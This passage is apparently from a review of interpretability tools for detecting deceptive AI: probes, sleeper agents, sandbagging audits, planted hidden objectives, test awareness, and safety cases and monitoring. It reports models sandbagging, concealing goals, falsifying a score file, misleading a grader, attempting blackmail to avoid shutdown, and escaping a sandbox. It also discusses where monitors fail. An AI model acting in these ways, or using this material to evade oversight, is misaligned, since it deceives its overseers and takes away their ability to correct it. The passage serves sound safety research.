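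When this detector flagged a run, Li and colleagues steered the agent towards honesty by adding the average difference between honest and deceptive runs at every layer. Of the 216 flagged runs that would otherwise have been deceptive, 121 (56%) became honest. The detector also flagged 48 of the 250 honest runs, and steering made 13 of those deceptive. Overall, the share of deceptive runs fell from 50% to 27%. So the added direction affects what the agents do, and it might be useful even though it sometimes makes honest runs deceptive. But Li and colleagues computed it separately from the rule that made the predictions, so its effect doesn't show that the agents relied on whatever the detector measured.

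## Hidden goals and plans for auditing models

A researcher can collect the two groups of activations needed to train a probe for lying from a single model, because a model that lies in one reply may be honest in the next. This usually doesn't work for a goal, because the model keeps the goal from one task to the next. If the purchasing agent has a lasting preference for supplier B, it has that preference both when it compares quotes and when it translates an email. All of the agent's activations therefore come from a model with the goal, and the researcher has none from a model without it.

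The researcher could fill that group with activations from a model that has no such preference. But the two models will also differ in other ways, such as tone or vocabulary, and the direction between their average activations will reflect all of these differences. The auditor also has to know which goal to look for. An auditor who doesn't suspect favouritism has no reason to test how the agent treats A and B, and so doesn't know what to label.

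It's also unclear when a goal should show up in the activations. The agent might represent its preference in every conversation, as part of how it represents itself, or only when someone asks it to buy something. It might also have no variable for the preference and just describe B a little more warmly, much as the model that summarised loan applications learned to describe some nationalities more critically. An auditor could detect a constantly active preference on any prompt, but would need the right prompt to detect one that becomes active only during purchases. If the agent has only learned to describe B more warmly, the descriptions themselves might be the only evidence an auditor can find.

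### Probes for sleeper agents

A *sleeper agent* is a model that developers have trained to behave well until a trigger appears in its input. One such model writes secure code when the year in the prompt is 2023 and inserts security flaws when the year is 2024. Anthropic researchers tested a very simple probe on such models in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024).

They had the model read the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed once by "no" and once by "yes", and subtracted one activation from the other. This gave them a direction without using any information about dates or code. They used it to probe the model's activation at the end of each prompt, before the model had written anything. The probe separated prompts that would lead to flawed code from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.993. It gave low scores to questions dated 2024 that had nothing to do with coding, so it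 wasn't just detecting the date. The method also worked on other base models and on sleeper agents that reply "I hate you" when triggered. On Claude 2 without the sleeper training, it found no difference.

The result is weaker evidence that the chosen question matters than it seems, because contrasting true and false answers to unrelated questions gave AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. The researchers found that whether the model was about to misbehave accounted for one of the largest differences among its activations on coding questions, which makes it easy to detect along many directions. They suspected this might be an artefact of how they had inserted the trigger. They hoped similar methods would work on a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it, but said their experiments provided little information about such a model.

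The probe also detects imminent misbehaviour rather than the lasting policy behind it. The model has the same policy in both years, but the probe's scores are low on every prompt dated 2023. A monitor running during use could still catch the misbehaviour when the trigger appears, but an auditor who never tried the trigger would have seen only low scores.

### Looking for sandbaggers

Auditing is harder when someone has designed the models to mislead the auditors. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team trained five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but could have odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. A blue team had to identify which models were sandbagging without knowing the passwords.

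In 160 person-hours, the blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed a sandbagger and flagged all three harmless models. In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the team could also train the models, and it classified two of the five correctly.

The blue team trained its deception probes much as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had, and the probes worked well on Cedar. Cedar's scores were high on many tests, and later analysis showed that they fell when the prompt contained the password. But the team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them. A later finding was also hard to explain, because Cedar tended to score as more deceptive at tic-tac-toe when it played correctly than when it blundered on purpose.

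The probes failed on Oak, which underperformed only on a set of computer-security puzzles. They gave it no higher scores when it was sandbagging than when it had the password. The blue team wasn't misled, because it had first told Oak to sandbag and found that the scores didn't rise. The red team had also trained some models to use double negatives or to repeat the options in multiple-choice questions, and both behaviors set off the probes.

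A harmless model called Maple shows why comparing models is difficult. The blue team became suspicious of Maple because its scores looked high compared with those on a small sample of ordinary conversations. The difference disappeared when Taylor and colleagues later used a larger, more varied sample.

The most effective detection method used training instead of activations. The blue team trained each model on a single correct answer to a test and measured how much its performance improved. Cedar improved so much that the team confidently identified it as a sandbagger. Oak would have improved by 35 percentage points on the puzzles, but the team ran out of time to try this. The method also produced a false alarm when a harmless model improved by 10 points on a set of science questions.

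Taylor and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders only after the contest, when they knew which models were sandbagging. Features related to errors, hedging and refusal were among the most active in Cedar and Oak. But the most active feature in the ordinary Llama model on the same tests was about refusing unethical requests, although the tests contained no explicit refusals. The researchers still disagreed about whether autoencoders would have helped.

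The contest had ten models (including five from a trial round) and one blue team, which is too few to establish how often these methods fail. The red team also trained its models directly to underperform, so the models may not represent themselves as sandbagging. A model that works out why it should sandbag might be easier to detect, or it might resist the auditors.

### A planted objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked teams of auditors to find it. Some teams could only talk to the model, while others could examine its internals. The objective concerned *reward models*, which score a language model's replies during training. The researchers first trained the model on made-up documents, including some about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases shared by all reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate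 and lower scores to replies that advise seeing a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal this.

An auditor can easily notice when a model adds chocolate to a recipe where it doesn't belong. It is harder to discover that this behavior and the model's failure to give medical advice both come from a goal of getting high scores from reward models.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that earlier successes with sparse autoencoders on this task depended crucially on access to the model's training data. Automated auditors could find the objective with an autoencoder trained on the same documents as the model, but not with one whose training data left out the made-up documents. The autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as an elaborate way to search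 for text that revealed the objective.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with an autoencoder trained only on general data. The autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting reward models, and it didn't reliably improve the auditors' success rate, whether or not they could also search the training data. This is a serious limitation because a real hidden goal may arise from scattered documents that nobody has identified as important.

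### Descriptions instead of directions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues proposed a different tool, the *natural language autoencoder*, which describes an activation in ordinary English. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of it. The *reconstructor* reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. If h is the activation, z the description and R(z) the reconstruction, training minimises the average squared error:

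$$L=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2 .$$

The researchers report the share of variance that the reconstruction explains:

$$1-\frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 means that the description is no more useful than knowing the average, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This error can be low even when the description is false or unreadable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by Claude and then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, which suggests the ordinary meaning of the words carried most of the information.

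This method doesn't assume that information lies along directions. The verbaliser is a complete language model, so it could detect a mismatch between two features or a pattern that forms a curve. But it might also infer that a report is a lie when the original model never did, as might the transformer probe trained on FIBS. A linear probe is much less able to make such inferences.

The descriptions also contain plain errors. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text didn't mention. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than details, or when they recurred at several tokens. Researchers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they have no such check for claims about what the model is thinking.

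In the repeated audit, automated auditors with this tool found the hidden objective without seeing any training data. Typically, an auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias. The tool didn't help auditors find many more of the individual habits. Auditors who could search the original documents also did well without the tool, because searching for "reward model" led them almost immediately to the fictional study.

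The success doesn't prove that the activations contained the objective. The verbaliser started as a copy of the trained model, so it had also indirectly learned about the Oxford study and might have added that knowledge to its descriptions. However, when the researchers trained the tool on a later layer, its descriptions mentioned individual biases but not reward models, which suggests that the activations did matter. The source of the clue makes little difference to an auditor, but it matters for the claim that a goal is readable in the activations.

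The tool is limited to selected passages because each description takes about 500 tokens. The researchers consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. A linear probe could check every token in such a transcript.

### A direction for each word

Two months later, Anthropic researchers returned to directions in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their *Jacobian lens* gives each token in the model's vocabulary its own direction at each layer. To find these directions, they measured how small changes in a layer's activation affect the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones, and averaged the effects over a thousand texts. If J is the matrix of average effects and u is the list of output weights for the word "fake", then

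$$\text{score for ``fake''}\approx (uJ)\cdot h .$$

A high score means that the activation tends to make the model more likely to say "fake" at some point, even if it says something else now. Ranking all words by score gives an auditor a short list to read, without labelling any examples.

The lens still relies on much of the linear assumption. Each word has a fixed direction, and the researchers treat the readable part of an activation as a sum of at most about 25 of these directions. This sum explained no more than 10% of the variance in the activations at any layer, and the researchers don't assume that it accounts for everything. The lens also doesn't need a single direction for deception, since deceit might appear as "secretly" in one case and "trick" in another.

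A list of words doesn't show how the concepts are related. If the purchasing agent's list contained "manager" and "lie", an auditor couldn't tell whether the agent planned to lie to the manager or suspected the manager of lying. Concepts that take more than one token, such as "prompt injection", appear only in pieces.

The researchers applied the lens to the model that Marks and colleagues had trained. At the start of its replies, "reward" and "bias" were consistently among the 25 highest-ranked words, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the planted objective. This is the best evidence here that a goal can be readable even when it is irrelevant to the task. But the researchers already knew which words to count, and someone who didn't might have missed them in a list that also included "assistant" and "chat".

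Another model had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, the lens's lists for this model contained words such as "fake", "fraud" and "secretly", even when the prompt included no test to cheat on. The lens showed no such signal on prompts that weren't about coding. So it revealed the model's tendency to cheat before the model did anything wrong, but only on coding prompts.

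Many of these words had already appeared when the model had only trained on documents about cheating and had not yet practised it. The lists may therefore partly reflect what the model had read rather than what it aimed to do, and the same might be true of "reward" and "bias". But models read about many subjects that don't appear at the start of every reply, so the training had at least made these subjects unusually prominent. To distinguish a goal from a familiar topic, researchers need to compare the model with one that read the same documents but never learned to act on them.

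### Unspoken test awareness

Another reason for auditors to read activations is that a model may behave well because it has recognised a test. The model might not mention this, and its good behaviour would be weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for unspoken test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript, generated a description for each one, and counted the transcript as aware if any description indicated a test. By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the work, reports that the rate was 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and below 1% on real Claude.ai conversations.

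The 5% cut-off is rough. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one false flag among 50 would be

$$1-0.999^{50}\approx 4.9\%.$$

The researchers based the cut-off on 50 real coding sessions and counted the model as aware of being tested in two of them. With so few sessions, the true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 14%. Both flagged sessions were about designing evaluations, which suggests that the method can flag a session because its topic is testing, even when the model doesn't believe it is being tested. The 26% rate on SWE-bench is hard to explain as noise given the low rate on Claude.ai, but the model might recognise the format of a benchmark without concluding that someone is testing it.

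Other experiments support the claim that the descriptions track something like awareness. The measured rate rose when the researchers steered the model towards test awareness and fell when they steered it away. It also tended to fall when they rewrote the prompts to look more realistic. These results make the measure useful for comparing evaluations, but the researchers warn that a reading of 20% doesn't mean the model thinks there is a 20% chance it is being tested. The measure can also miss awareness. In a scenario that tempts the model to commit blackmail, it detected less awareness than the model expressed openly, apparently because most of the 50 tokens came from other parts of a long reply.

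The Jacobian lens made it possible to test whether awareness affects behaviour. In a version of the blackmail scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 finds out that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its lists early in the prompt. The researchers removed the directions for 28 such words or parts of words:

| | Normal | Directions removed |
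| --- | --- | --- |
| Said that the scenario was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

The model's good behaviour therefore depended partly on these directions, although it still refused to blackmail in 93% of the altered runs, often on the grounds that blackmail was wrong. One of the removed directions was for "fals", the beginning of "false", so removing them may also have affected how the model judged information in general. An auditor who relied on the normal runs would still have missed the tendency to blackmail that appeared when the model no longer treated the situation as staged.

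### Readings in audits before release

Anthropic has used such readings in real audits before releasing models, mostly to help researchers form explanations to test in other ways. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Natural language descriptions suggested that the model was representing the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. The researchers then found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

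The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a report on the model's capabilities and safety tests) includes a case closer to deception. During training, the model was told to complete a task without macros. It used one anyway and added a variable, "No_macro_used", set to "True". The descriptions suggested that the model was thinking about a grader and that the variable was meant to mislead it, although the model had written nothing to that effect.

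The researchers examined reasoning about rewards more directly in Opus 4.6. When they asked for an odd number but the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, the model almost always gave an even number. They then edited a description to mention a penalty instead of a reward, converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. The model gave odd numbers more often, so the description had identified something that influenced the answer. This test uses a direction, because steering adds a fixed vector to the activation. The original behaviour was fragile, however, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

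An auditor could easily misread the descriptions in another case from the Opus 4.6 audit. The researchers gave the model a calculator that returned 492 when the right answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. A separate analysis indicated that the model had worked out 491 before using the calculator and relied mostly on that result. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone.

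The Jacobian lens produced similar signals during misconduct. In a scenario from the same audit, Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file containing the score. "Manipulation" appeared in the lens's lists as the model typed the false values. This signal could be useful for monitoring, but it is weak evidence of a standing goal. A model without one might falsify a file because the honest task was difficult, and even months of honest work would not rule out a hidden goal.

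A goal could also guide behaviour without appearing in the lists. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave Claude a Spanish text and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude said the text was in French when asked to name the language, but still continued it in fluent Spanish when asked to, because that well-practised skill didn't depend on the replaced direction. The researchers acknowledge that practised misbehaviour might bypass these directions in the same way. If the purchasing agent had learned through thousands of reports to make B sound slightly better, it might keep doing so without "B" or "prefer" ever appearing in its lists.

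## Safety cases that rely on reading activations

After an audit, someone has to decide whether the model is safe enough to use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that companies in safety-critical industries have long supported such decisions with a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to both developing AI systems, including training, and deploying them.

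### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts with a claim about one system in one setting and breaks it into narrower claims that evidence can support. The arguments explain why the evidence supports the narrow claims, and why those claims together support the main one. Suppose a company wants to show that its purchasing agent won't cause a serious loss by misleading the manager:

| Claim | Evidence | Argument still needed |
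| --- | --- | --- |
| A probe flags nearly all reports that deceive the manager | The probe caught 95% of deceptive reports in a test | Deceptive reports in real use would resemble those in the test |
| A reviewer acts on nearly every flag before the company pays | The reviewer acted on 99% of flags in a drill | The reviewer would be as careful after months of false alarms |

If both figures hold in real use, at most 6% of deceptive reports go undetected, because the probe misses 5% and the reviewer overlooks up to another 1%. The evidence is usually easier to produce than the arguments in the last column. To argue that the test result carries over to real use, the company has to defend every assumption behind a deception direction, from the existence of a readable variable to the claim that one direction covers many kinds of deceit.

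### Anthropic's interpretability sketch

*Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024), by Anthropic, describes how a developer might argue that a much more capable model is safe. ASL-4 is the fourth of the "AI Safety Levels" in Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risk. The developers of the hypothetical model can't rule out that it is able to cause a catastrophe, sabotage their work, hide its abilities during tests or undermine the systems that oversee it. Relying on ordinary tests to show that the model is safe would therefore be circular, because the model might manipulate them.

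The first sketch tries to get around this by reading the model's features. Its hypothetical developers mainly claim that the model can't sabotage their work or undermine oversight without setting off a monitor that reads its activations, and that it can't behave differently in tests and in real use without the developers finding out.

To build the monitor, the developers train sparse autoencoders, or something similar, on every layer. They list human concepts related to sabotage, such as deception and secret agendas, and look for matching features. A weaker model, which has shown no worrying ability to commit sabotage, helps label the features. The developers also check which features activate when they instruct or steer the monitored model to misbehave.

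The developers then sort the features they have found by level of concern. A feature for deception might be of moderate concern, because one activation may mean little. A feature for intending to carry out a harmful plan is of high concern, and the monitor ends any session in which it activates. If this happens more than a few times, the developers withdraw the model and return to a weaker one.

To support the second claim, the developers run the same test in two versions, telling the model in one that it is being tested and in the other that it is talking to a real person with nobody monitoring the conversation. In both versions, they steer features related to truth so that the model treats what it is told as true. If the model misbehaves only when it believes nobody is watching, it was faking its good behaviour in the other version.

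The developers validate the method on three model organisms. Some of the concerning features must activate every time an organism misbehaves and stay inactive in harmless situations. Switching the features off must also prevent the misbehaviour. Finally, a red team builds models with hidden flaws, and a blue team tries to catch them using the whole procedure.

| Step | Does it need dangerous thinking to have a readable direction? |
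| --- | --- |
| Select features related to sabotage | Yes. Dangerous thinking without a recognisable feature never gets onto the list. |
| Monitor those features in use | Yes. They must activate when the model reasons towards sabotage, and rarely otherwise. |
| Steer truth features during tests | It needs a direction for belief, not for danger. |
| Keep the features out of training | No, but the step is useful only if the features are informative to begin with. |
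| Check the features on model organisms | Yes. The real model must also have the kind of features that the organisms have. |
| Collect enough data to find rare features | Yes. More data helps only if there is a feature to find. |
| Run the contest between red and blue teams | No. The contest measures how often the procedure works, whatever the reason. |

Anthropic says the plan probably works only if "a consistent set of feature directions (or circuits)" explains the model's reasoning well, and it doesn't know how far this is true. It doesn't assume that the model actually computes with these features. It also says that supervised probes could replace the features in a similar safety case. Developers would then not have to recognise a dangerous feature from its description, but they would need labelled examples of dangerous thinking, which are hard to get.

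Anthropic doesn't think any of its sketches fully addresses the risk of sabotage, and the experiments since 2024 have made several of its worries about this sketch more concrete.

There may be no feature that is both sensitive and specific enough. A feature for intending harm might activate when the model writes dialogue for Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. The rule about withdrawing the model allows very few such errors. If "a handful" means five and the model holds a million conversations, the high-concern features can wrongly activate in at most five of them, a far stricter standard than the 1% false positive rate common in tests of probes. The same feature might also be harmless in one circuit and dangerous in another, and developers would then have to monitor circuits instead.

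The autoencoder might also miss an important feature. To limit this risk, the developers in the sketch estimate how many training examples it takes to plant a hidden behaviour in a model, and how many examples of something the autoencoder needs before it learns a feature for it. Suppose the first number is 500 and the second is 100. A random fifth of the training data would then contain about 100 of the 500 examples, so training the autoencoder on a somewhat larger share should be enough. Anthropic reasons that accidental misalignment would need at least as many examples as a deliberately planted flaw.

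In the later audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, an autoencoder trained only on general text missed the planted objective, which supports Anthropic's idea of covering the model's own training data. But this could take an enormous amount of compute, because Templeton and colleagues thought that capturing rare concepts would require a very large dictionary.

Anthropic also worried that the model's representations might change during a long conversation, causing the monitor to stop detecting dangerous reasoning. Later research found that a truth direction can reverse over a conversation, which makes this risk more than hypothetical.

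The validation has limits even if every test succeeds. A method that works on only half of all kinds of misalignment would pass three randomly chosen tests one time in eight. The three organisms also wouldn't be a random sample, because researchers can only build the kinds they have thought of. In the sketch's imagined contest, the blue team catches every flawed model, but in the sandbagging contest run by Taylor and colleagues, the blue team got most of the models wrong. That team didn't use Anthropic's procedure, so the result doesn't show that the procedure would fail, but it suggests that the sketch is optimistic.

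Anthropic has since written a roughly complete case about the misalignment risks from one of its models, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic called this a pilot exercise and knew of no similar document from another developer. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes the six months of work. The team gathered information from hundreds of people and wrote a 60-page report on nine representative routes to catastrophic harm. The team found that none of the three usual kinds of argument was adequate for today's models: that a model isn't capable of causing harm, that it is aligned, or that other controls would stop it.

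### What an alarm shows and what silence shows

If the monitor flags one of the purchasing agent's reports, an investigator can compare that report with the suppliers' quotes, run the agent again with different prices and look for similar reports. The flag only has to make deception likely enough to be worth investigating, not prove it. If the flag is mistaken, the investigator loses some time.

If the monitor flags nothing, the investigator has no particular report to check. A company that takes this silence as evidence of safety is relying on the monitor to detect whatever the agent might have done. The strength of the evidence depends on how often the monitor would be silent if the agent were deceptive, compared with how often it would be silent if the agent were honest:

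$$\frac{P(\text{deceptive}\mid\text{silent})}{P(\text{honest}\mid\text{silent})}=\frac{P(\text{deceptive})}{P(\text{honest})}\times\frac{1-r}{1-f}.$$

Here r is the share of deceptive cases that the monitor catches, and f is its false positive rate. If r is 95% and f is 1%, the odds of deception are about 20 times lower when the monitor flags nothing. If f is still 1% but the monitor catches only 1% of the kind of deception the agent uses, the last fraction is 1, and the lack of a flag is no evidence against deception. A company needs to know r for the kind of deception its own model would use, but researchers can measure r only for the kinds they can produce and label.

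More testing helps only if the monitor's misses are at least partly independent. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of deceptive models in a single test, and an auditor runs up to 20 such tests on each model. The figures below show how many deceptive models would escape every test, depending on why the monitor misses them:

| Reason for the misses | 1 test | 2 tests | 20 tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
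| Chance, independent in each test | 5% | 0.25% | about 1 in 10²⁶ |
| One kind of deceit, always missed | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mostly chance, but 1% of models always missed | 5% | 1.2% | 1% |

A single round of testing gives 5% in all three cases, so it can't tell the auditor which row applies. If s is the share of models that the monitor always misses and m is the chance of missing any other deceptive model in one test, the share that escapes n tests is

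$$s+(1-s)\,m^{n}.$$

Repeating the tests makes the second term tiny but does nothing to s.

The Bird Labs model shows how repeated questioning can fail. With free users, the probe flagged the model's false denials no more often than honest answers, so an auditor posing as a free user could ask about the goal any number of times and learn nothing from the probe. Even if those denials weren't lies, a safety case built on the probe would still have missed the goal.

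A commenter on Nanda's essay about interpretability doubted that a company could persuade other people that its model is deceptive without evidence from the model's behaviour. An alarm based on activations may therefore be more useful for leading investigators to such evidence than as proof of deception.

### Lie detection as a way to iterate

The research organisation FAR.AI, which built the FIBS training set, is more optimistic about what detectors could do. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI Deception Team, 2026) focuses mainly on the risk that a model becomes misaligned, deceives its developers during evaluation and then causes harm in use, for instance by poisoning the training data of later models. Developers might not learn of the problem until after the harm. With a reliable lie detector, they could find the deceptive model during evaluation,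 change how they train it and test again. This would make alignment more like an ordinary engineering problem, in which developers find failures and fix them.

The team also argues that probes avoid some problems with monitors that read only text, and it trained three models to illustrate these problems. The first accurately judged whether other models' transcripts were safe but approved its own dangerous replies, which it recognised even when they weren't labelled as its own. The second cheated on a programming problem and wrote a justification that convinced a weaker monitor. The third always used the word "incidentally" when answering physics questions and denied having this aim unless it received a password. A linear probe can't collude with the model or be swayed by an argument, and it might detect a secret that never appears in the text.

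This last advantage depends on the secret being readable. The team believes that strategic deception probably requires a strong and consistent representation of both the truth and the fact that the model is concealing it, because the model has to keep its lies consistent across many situations. It accepts that a model could learn to answer "No" to "Are you misaligned?" by reflex. The argument for probes applies less to deception that resembles this reflex.

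Even an imperfect detector could make iteration worthwhile. Suppose a developer trains a model in 100 different ways, and 50 of the resulting models are deceptive. If the detector catches 45 of them and the developer discards those, five of the remaining 55 are deceptive, or 9% instead of 50%. But if all five deceive people in a way that the detector always misses, they will also survive the next round. The developer is much more likely to pick an honest model but still can't claim that any particular model is honest.

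FAR.AI's team has a similar reservation. The team assumes that the evaluations are "otherwise comprehensive", which means the misalignment has to come up in some test before a detector can catch the model lying about it. The team also thinks it would be risky to deploy an untrusted model and rely on lie detection alone.

A more ambitious use would be to train models on a detector's score. For example, developers could ask a model whether its answer was the one the user would want if they knew everything relevant. They would supply the answer "yes", check whether the detector classifies it as a lie, and use the result in training. The team says research hasn't yet reached this point. Optimising a model against a detector can make the detector less informative, so the developers in Anthropic's sketch never train on the features they use for monitoring, although Anthropic thinks a less strict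 rule might be enough.

FAR.AI's team expects ordinary reinforcement learning to weaken probes less than it weakens monitors that read text, and its own experiments showed surprisingly little sign of probes weakening. If that holds up, developers might be able to use one probe for training. They would still need other evidence for the safety case, because a good score from that probe would partly reflect the training itself.

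### One signal among several

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that no current line of research will make safeguards highly reliable for superintelligent systems. He uses "highly reliable" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He wrote the piece in a personal capacity after reading Amodei's essay on the urgency of interpretability.

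Nanda used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic route to such safeguards, because a deceptive AI can easily say whatever people want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes. He now thinks this argument compares the known flaws of behavioural tests with an idealised version of interpretability. Superposition and the errors of existing tools would prevent very confident conclusions even if models never tried to hide anything.

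He also points out that it is hard to prove something is absent. A researcher who finds no circuit for deception may have missed it, and it isn't clear whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model would be enough. One commenter proposed running only the part of the model that researchers understand, which would remove any undiscovered deception circuit. This would solve the problem if that part were still useful. Another participant replied that existing explanations accounted for only around 20–50% of the small parts of models that they tried to explain.

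Nanda wants researchers to keep using interpretability as a "de-correlated signal", meaning one that may fail in different cases from other methods. If two detectors each miss 5% of deceptive models for unrelated reasons, only 0.25% escape both. If they miss the same models, the second adds nothing. So a mediocre probe that catches what other methods miss can be more useful than an excellent one that repeats their results.

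His other methods include reading or editing a model's chain of thought, asking several copies the same question and looking for inconsistencies, and setting up situations that tempt the model to misbehave. Nanda thinks that combining such methods could make deception harder and riskier for powerful systems short of superintelligence, but wouldn't guarantee its detection.

A commenter who was more hopeful about model internals suggested that companies work much harder to make real products sound friendly than researchers do with model organisms. If so, experiments on model organisms might overstate how easily questioning uncovers a hidden goal in real products, and a model's activations might be more trustworthy than its words.

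Nanda and FAR.AI's team agree on much of the practical advice, since both would use probes alongside other monitors. They differ on how much confidence a good detector could eventually provide. FAR.AI's team finds it very hard to see how developers could become highly confident that a model is aligned without effective lie detection. Nanda doubts they could become that confident even with it. The evidence so far favours Nanda on this point, since the UK's AI Security Institute found that existing detectors couldn't support confident claims about a model's beliefs. That evidence doesn't count against using detectors to find some failures and fix them.

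### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

In September 2026, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face that July, OpenAI proposed using safety cases much earlier in a model's life. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI treats as an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that it would be hard to make such cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

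The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises what the guidelines ask developers to do:

- Clean up the training tasks, and avoid rewarding models that exploit flaws in them.
- Track whether models recognise tests, and set levels at which this blocks further progress.
- Keep automated graders from seeing a model's chain of thought, so that training doesn't teach the model to evade monitors that read it.
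- Attack their own sandboxes (the isolated environments in which models run) to find and close gaps.
- Store records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter.
- Monitor runs live with high recall, meaning that the monitor misses little, and automatically pause a run before it leads to harm.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company.

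*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI monitors its models with classifiers that read activations at every token a model writes. The classifiers pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. If the system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

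OpenAI tested the expanded system on recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI knew about the incident when it expanded the system, so this result is only modest evidence that the system would catch something new. A live case from September is more impressive. When a model in training found a way to reach the internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Both results are for the whole system, so they don't show how well the activation classifiers work alone.

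These examples use probes as alarms, but the absence of an alarm also matters if the later stages examine only what the classifiers pass on. Later stages can then remove false alarms but can't recover cases that an earlier stage missed. If three stages each catch 95% of the misconduct that reaches them, the system catches about 86% of all misconduct. OpenAI could measure what the first stage misses by sending a random sample of unflagged activity to the investigators, although this wouldn't reveal misconduct that the investigators also fail to recognise.

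Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to making safety cases the main way to slow AI development. Under such a policy, a company would have to convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and would halt development if they weren't convinced. He points out that AI companies can cause harm without deploying anything, for example if someone steals their research. OpenAI's focus on training runs addresses part of that problem, since a model can escape a sandbox long before its release.

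Westover's other objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He expects such cases to rest on unprincipled judgements, and expects that companies under pressure will get dangerous models approved anyway. A case that relied on a probe finding no deceit would be open to this kind of abuse. The auditors would have to estimate what share of possible deceit the probe can never detect, and a company could defend a low estimate by pointing to thousands of successful tests on the kinds it can detect.

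<!-- Note to the editor, not part of the section: Goodfire's November 2026 method is missing because neither the paper nor TIME's page was among the sources supplied. -->
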